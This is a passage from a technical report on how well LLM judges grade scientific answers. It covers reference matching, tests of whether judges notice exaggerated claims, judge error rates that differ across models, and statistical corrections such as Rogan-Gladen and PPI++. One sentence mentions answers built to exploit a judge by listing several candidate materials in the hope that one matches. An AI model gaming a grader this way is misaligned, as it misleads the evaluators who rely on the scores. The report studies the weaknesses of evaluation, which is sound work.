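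Judges did less well when choosing the better of two answers without such specific criteria. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (2025), Szymanski and colleagues found that specialists agreed with the judge 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

The best results come from judges that compare a short answer with a reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, first tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check every answer. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π, which is nearly the same as Cohen's kappa. (For the earlier table of 100 answers, both are 0.48.)

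| Way of grading | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A very small model that had the reference answer graded far better than a model about 400 times its size that didn't. Multiple choice did worst because the tested model often picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without seeing the options.

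Chandak and colleagues then used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects at a lower level. They removed the answer options and had four models answer freely. Two of the researchers independently graded about 800 answers from each benchmark, using web search and calculators. The larger judges agreed with one grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Without the reference answers, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini did worse, and more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

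This is strong evidence that current models can match short scientific answers to a reference, but weaker evidence that they can replace a scientist. The graders and the judge all worked from the reference answer, so an error in it would have misled them all. The graders kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to have a single right answer, 126 from GPQA-Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. Numerical answers had to be within 1% of the reference, a rule that SFE lacks.

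SFE's band-gap question resembles the questions that passed this filter, but the question about why it rained in eastern China doesn't. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test answers designed to exploit the judge, such as ones that list several possible materials in the hope that one matches.

### Testing whether a judge notices a scientific change

A judge can agree with experts for the wrong reasons. If good answers in a test tend to be longer, a judge that only measures length will agree with the experts fairly often.

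Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers people preferred from surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of letters. The best program correctly predicted 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. On a collection of scientific claims built by some of the same researchers, it got 99.6% right, because the preferred versions had a recognisable form. A judge could therefore agree with 99% of those labels by detecting that form, without assessing the content of the claims.

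A construct-validity test avoids this problem by changing one scientifically relevant thing and keeping the rest of the text as similar as possible. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a claim goes beyond its evidence:

1. A language model edits a scientific sentence. Some edits make the claim broader ("in this basin" becomes "in all basins"), some make it stronger ("may reduce" becomes "reduces"), and some change only the form.
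2. A model from a second family checks that the facts are the same and that only the intended feature changed.
3. Three people, who don't know which version is the original, decide whether one claims too much.
4. Judges from other model families grade both versions.
5. The researchers convert each judge's grades into verdicts, using a cut-off at which the judge keeps its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits.

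The last step makes the judges comparable. Without it, a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would appear perfectly sensitive.

Of 478 edited sentences, 246 exaggerations and 96 harmless edits passed the human check. These are the averages for seven judges:

| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Broader | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring field | Broader | 44.5% |
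| One observation turned into a general rule | Broader | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Broader | 29.9% |
| Experimental conditions left out | Stronger | 37.9% |
| Word such as "substantially" added | Stronger | 23.5% |
| Word such as "may" removed | Stronger | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Different formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |

The judges responded to exaggeration, since even removing "may" changed more verdicts than any harmless edit. But they missed most of it. All seven detected broader claims more often than stronger ones, on average 38% of the time compared with 26%. Length can't easily explain this difference, because both types of edit changed it by about the same amount.

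The judges also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56% of the exaggerations, while Llama 4 Scout did so after only 9%. Claude was noisy, giving the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. But noise would have affected the harmless edits too, and Claude changed its verdict after only 8% of those, so noise isn't the main reason for the 56%.

All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the leading models of 2026 may do much better. The edits were also subtler than most errors in SFE. For example, a judge given a reference answer of 5,402 K should easily mark 7,000 K as wrong. The result is more relevant to SFE's paragraphs, in which a model might write that a trough "caused" the rain when the evidence shows only that it may have contributed.

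A judge can also detect an error but give it too little weight. In one example from Shih and colleagues, Phi-4 had to count and name the labelled periods in a chart. It gave the right number, four, but made up all the names. Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, identified the names as invented and still awarded 3 points out of 5. The rubric allows this score for a partly correct answer, but a scientist who needed the names would find the answer useless.

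SFE's developers could test the construct validity of their judge, GPT-4o. For each open question, an expert would change one important detail in a correct answer, such as the gap type, a unit or the source of the moisture. The expert would also reword the original answer without changing its content. If GPT-4o is a valid judge, it should grade the altered version lower than the original and the reworded version the same. Changing a k-point would be an especially useful test, because GPT-4o has nothing to check it against and would probably give both versions the same grade.

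### New models and new fields

A judge that passes such tests may still fail on answers from a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared judges on two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions in four subjects. A program removed the final option letter from each answer. The judge then decided, without the answer key, whether the reasoning led to the right option.

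Two rates describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. These are some of the results for the judge Mistral Large:

| Subject and model | Right by the answer key | Accepted by the judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemma 3 12B | 73.8% | 77.6% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 82.2% | 0.95 | 0.57 |
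| Biology, Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 69.9% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Biology, Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% | 82.6% | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Law, Gemma 3 12B | 33.4% | 72.3% | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Law, Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8% | 69.8% | 0.84 | 0.34 |

In biology, the judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's right answers but only three quarters of Gemma's, so it put Qwen 13 points ahead when Gemma was 5 points better. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same error, so a bias towards models from the judge's own family can't explain it. In law, Mistral Large accepted most of the wrong answers and gave both models more than twice the score they deserved.

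A judge with a reference answer should make far fewer errors than these. But the results show that an agreement figure averaged over several models and subjects can hide large differences between them. SFE covers five disciplines and has been used to test models that didn't exist when its developers chose the judge. Checking GPT-4o's grades for o3's chemistry answers, for example, would not show how well it grades Gemini 3 Pro's astronomy answers.

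### Correcting a judge's scores with a small expert-marked sample

If experts mark a sample of the answers, researchers can estimate the LLM judge's error rates and correct its average score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this for judges that mark answers as right or wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

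Let $\theta$ be the true share of right answers, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so the share it accepts is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The denominator is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

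In the earlier table of 100 answers, the judge's sensitivity is 10/20 = 0.50 and its specificity is 75/80 = 0.9375. Its pass rate of 0.15 becomes

$$\frac{0.15+0.9375-1}{0.4375}=0.20$$

This must match the expert's figure because the error rates come from the same 100 answers. The correction becomes useful on answers that no expert has marked. If the judge accepts 28% of a stronger model's answers, the corrected figure is about 50%. The gap between the two models is then 13 points in the judge's raw scores and 30 points after correction.

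The method makes several assumptions:

- The expert's marks are right. If they aren't, the correction estimates what the expert would have said, including the expert's mistakes.
- The marked answers are a random sample, not the easiest ones to mark.
- The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new answers as on the marked ones.
- The judge does better than chance, because the formula divides by J.

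The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. If the expert marked $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers, and the judge alone graded $n$ others, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

The three terms are the uncertainties in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. If the judge grades 800 answers from the stronger model, the corrected 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 77%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, which the researchers estimated from only 20 right answers, so having the judge grade more answers would barely narrow the interval. If an expert marked 100 of the stronger model's answers instead, the interval would be about 40% to 60%.

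### Reusing the correction for another model

Marking one model's answers and reusing the error rates for all the others would save the most work. It is also the riskiest approach. If experts mark only model B's answers, the error in model A's corrected score is, apart from sampling error,

$$\frac{\theta_A\,\Delta q_1-(1-\theta_A)\,\Delta q_0}{J_B}$$

Here $\Delta q_1$ is the judge's sensitivity for A minus its sensitivity for B, and $\Delta q_0$ is the same difference for specificity. In the biology test, with Gemma as A and Qwen as B, the formula predicts an error of −46 points. Fiedler found a corrected score of 24% for Gemma, whereas the answer key gave 77%.

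The reused correction also made the comparison of the two models worse:

| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Corrected with error rates from Qwen's answers | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |

The third row is the most misleading because it looks precise but excludes the true value by a wide margin. Separate error rates at least show that the judge can't settle the question.

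Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against reusing a correction. But a small difference doesn't guarantee that reuse is safe. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough that it could have been due to chance, yet the reused correction still put Gemma 9 points behind even though the models were practically equal.

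This limits the savings, because researchers need expert marks for both models to find out whether one model's error rates apply to the other. They can reuse the rates for later tests of the same models only after this check.

### How much expert work a judge can save

A newer method, PPI++, starts from the expert's average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{marked}})$$

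$\bar Y$ is the share of marked answers that the expert accepts, and $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{marked}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the unmarked and marked answers. The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 for a poor judge, so its grades have little effect on the estimate. The method also works for average grades on a scale like SFE's, without a cut-off for "acceptable".

Suppose the judge from the 100-answer table also grades 700 more answers by the same model and accepts 17% of them. The best weight is about 0.48, so the estimate is 0.20 + 0.48 × (0.17 − 0.15) = 0.21. These are the 95% margins of error for a true score of about 20%:

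| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Expert's 100 marks alone | ±7.8 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction of the judge's 700 grades | ±15 points |
| PPI++ with both | ±7.0 points |

The 700 extra grades are worth about as much as 27 more marks from the expert. The method saves a lot of expert work only where the judge already agrees closely with the expert. If $r$ is the correlation between their marks, the method can save at most a share $r^2$ of the expert's work, however many answers the judge grades. Here $r$ is 0.49, so the limit is 24%. With a correlation of 0.97, about what Chandak and colleagues found for matching mathematical answers, the limit would be 94%.

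Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a related limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than half. This is a serious problem for judges that have to work out the answer themselves, because the newest models are often better than any available judge. Giving the judge a reference answer can help it avoid this limit.

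PPI++ did better than the other methods in Fiedler's tests, but an unlucky choice of marked answers can still skew its estimates. With the same number of marks as the reused correction, it correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen in biology, but by 15 points instead of 5. The judge was so poor that the estimate depended mainly on the marked answers, and Gemma had probably done unusually well on those.

Experts would need about 27 hours to mark 100 random SFE answers from each of the 16 models, at one minute per answer, which is roughly the pace of Chandak and colleagues' graders. This would show whether GPT-4o is much too strict or too lenient with a particular model, but it would not settle close comparisons, such as the one between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are 2.5 points apart. In the same time, experts could instead mark every judged answer from those two models, so that comparing them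 would no longer depend on GPT-4o.
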